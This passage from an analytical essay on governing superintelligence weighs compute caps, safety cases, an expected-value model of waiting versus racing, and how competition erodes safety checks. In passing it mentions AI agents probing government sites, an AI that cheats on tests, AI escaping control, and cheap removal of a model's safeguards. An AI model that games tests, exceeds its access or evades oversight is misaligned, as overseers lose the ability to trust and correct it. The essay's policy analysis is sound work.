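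Amadori is "very confident" that a superpower about to lose the race would commit open acts of war. This seems too confident. Only the United States had atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, but the Soviet Union did not go to war to end that monopoly, and the United States did not attack to keep it. Amadori could reply that a superintelligence would give its owner a far greater advantage, but this only makes war more likely.

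Aguirre wants people to build narrower tools instead. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence in one system. The drug company could still use a superhuman chemistry program that suggested molecules but could not order materials or run trials. Aguirre would cap the computing power that developers can use to train and run AI, and make them strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties. He thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a few companies make the specialised chips.

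A fixed cap on computing power would become less effective as AI methods improved, so governments would have to keep lowering it. If the cap were set at a thousandth of the computing power needed for a dangerous system, and the amount needed halved every year, the cap would stop working after about ten years.

Newport points out that the systems that play games, predict protein structures and drive cars have little to do with large language models. Governments could therefore restrain OpenAI and Anthropic without stopping AI progress in general.

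Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow development without banning superintelligence. In a September 2026 essay, he warned that AI agents could take over the internet within six months, according to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly supported him. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) describes his three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too.

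Outside evaluators might have connected the warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack. But they would also need the authority to stop a training run, or at least to alert someone who could. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments, so one company can't carry them out alone.

When OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026, the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, the Associated Press reports in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). One way to justify such confidence is a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

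A safety case for the drug company's research AI might begin with the claim that the AI will not cause any patient to receive an unapproved drug over the next six months. The company could support this by showing that the AI cannot place orders, that staff check every shipment and that the checks caught planted errors. A reviewer would then look for gaps, such as a supplier that accepts orders by email. Supporting such a specific claim is easier than showing that the AI is safe in general, but the company would need a new case whenever it gave the AI more access. If the company decides whether its own case is good enough, competition may affect its decision.

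In a remark that appears in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), LeCun says that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will control what information people receive. If he is right, rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow could increase that danger.

### Does "unproven" mean "do not build"?

Nobody has shown that people could control a superintelligence, but that alone doesn't mean nobody should build one. The first person to receive a human heart transplant had no proof that the operation would work, but he was dying, he had agreed to it, and its failure would not have killed anyone else. Someone who wants a ban therefore also has to argue that failure would be catastrophic for everyone and that waiting is better.

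The opposite argument, that development should continue because nobody has proved that control will fail, is worse. A lack of proof that an untested parachute will fail is no reason to jump with it. People who want to continue development need evidence that control is likely enough to work, or that stopping would be more dangerous.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on these extra premises. Suppose a developer could build a superintelligence now or wait ten years for better methods of control. Control has a 90% chance of working now and a 99% chance after the delay. A controlled superintelligence is worth 100 now or 90 after the delay, no superintelligence is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. If the developer waits, there is a 70% chance that everyone else waits too. Otherwise, a less careful rival builds one soon, with an 80% chance of controlling it.

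- Building now: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −10
- Waiting, if everyone waits: 0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = 79.1
- Waiting, if the rival builds: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−1,000) = −120
- Waiting overall: 0.7 × 79.1 + 0.3 × (−120) ≈ 19

Waiting is better on these assumptions. In the table, one assumption changes at a time, and the developer can decide after ten years not to build if building would still be worth less than 0.

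| Changed assumption | Build now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | 19 | Wait |
| Only a 40% chance that everyone waits | −10 | −40 | Build now |
| The rival is equally careful (90% chance of control) | −10 | 52 | Wait |
| The developer already has a 95% chance of control | 45 | 19 | Build now |
| Ten years of research achieve nothing | −10 | −36 | Build now |
| A catastrophe is ten times worse | −910 | −576 | Wait |

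With these invented numbers, waiting is better if the chance that everyone waits is above about 55%. Making the catastrophe ten times worse only lowers this threshold to about 53%, because it also makes the careless rival more dangerous. So people can agree that extinction would be unimaginably bad and still disagree about whether to wait.

If a rival would be just as careful, waiting is better no matter how likely the rival is to build, as long as there is some chance that everyone waits. The case for building first therefore depends heavily on the claim that others would be more reckless. Tegmark says the heads of AI companies usually tell him in private that superintelligence is so dangerous that only they can build it safely, which can be true of at most one of them.

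The answer also changes if the developer's present chance of control is 93% instead of 90%, and nobody can estimate it that precisely. LeCun and MIRI disagree about this probability by far more than three percentage points, so they could accept the same payoffs and reasoning and still reach opposite conclusions.

One might also object that the whole method lets a developer gamble with everyone's lives if the expected benefits are large enough, though most people never agreed to this. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk-management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" and require action to reduce it. The study it reports counted a million deaths as a catastrophe, far fewer than in an extinction. Under such a framework, a developer with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe could not justify building now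 by pointing to a careless rival.

Waiting still leaves a 6.7% chance of catastrophe in this example, down from 10%, and the rival accounts for 6 of those 6.7 percentage points. Raising the chance that everyone waits from 70% to 90% would increase the value of waiting from 19 to 59. Making control perfect after ten years, instead of 99% reliable, would increase it only to 27. This supports ControlAI's emphasis on international agreement, at least if one is achievable.

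### How competition can leave a solvable problem unsolved

Suppose two companies know of ten safety checks. Each check takes a month and reduces the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. One company skips a check to get a month ahead, which hardly changes the risk. Its rival skips one to catch up, so the first company skips another. Eventually both have skipped all ten and neither is ahead, but each company's system carries ten percentage points more risk, which both knew how to avoid.

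Amadori describes this pressure to cut corners and expects it to ease only when even the least careful developer is too frightened to go further, and there is no particular reason why that point should be safe. Customers don't provide much protection, because they only need an AI that is safe enough to be useful. For example, a software engineer might accept an AI that sometimes cheats on tests, as long as the engineer usually catches it. The same AI might then take over the work of AI research, where nobody has yet seen how it fails.

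Amadori also says that "all alignment work is capabilities work", giving the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. It made chatbots better behaved but also much more useful, which helped start the current race. Capabilities are also easier to measure than safety, so they tend to improve faster. This is a real problem, but "all" is too strong, because the tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra did not make the model more capable.

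Geoffrey Irving, who helped devise the debate method, thinks companies overstate the importance of competition. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he puts the chance of human extinction at about one half and says that companies could stop unilaterally. A company that stopped would remove one competitor and might make others less afraid of losing. It could not be sure that a reckless rival would follow, but companies that keep racing don't know that all their rivals would refuse to stop.

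Governments face the same pressure, though some of their advisers have doubts about the race. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of American national security professionals, including former senior officials and retired officers. A majority thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute supported the survey, so it would be good for an independent group to repeat it.

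### If control worked

Nielsen thinks both sides pay too much attention to whether an AI would escape control. A superintelligence that did exactly what people told it to could still help a doomsday cult design a virus. Developers could train it to refuse, but others could use similar techniques to build one that didn't, or remove the restrictions from a published model. He cites an experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model far more helpful with dangerous biology.

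His argument depends on what Bostrom calls the *vulnerable world hypothesis*, that some cheap and easily made technology may be capable of destroying civilisation. Nobody knows whether such a technology exists. If it does, a superintelligence could help people find it much sooner, and the same understanding of nature that produces new medicines might also reveal it.

Nielsen therefore fears that alignment research can make things worse. It makes AI easier to sell, which speeds up development, but it does nothing about people who want to misuse AI. In a postscript, he compares this to a swimmer who knows that stronger arms would help and trains them until the rest of their swimming suffers. He would rather more effort went into institutions and defences outside the AI companies.

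The best reply, as Nielsen acknowledges, is that people usually deal with new dangers as they appear, as when countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and that people would also have superintelligent help. He answers that institutions may not adapt fast enough and that some weapons are much easier to use than to defend against.

Nielsen is right that control would not be enough. But he goes too far in saying it is not the fundamental issue, because laws and institutions can govern a superintelligence only if somebody can make it comply. Whether alignment research does more harm than good also depends on how much it speeds up AI, which he doesn't estimate.

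If people could control a superintelligence, they would still have to decide who should control it. If thousands of people could each command one, Nielsen's cult might be among them. If a single company or government kept the only one, that company or government might become the permanent dictatorship that Amadori fears.
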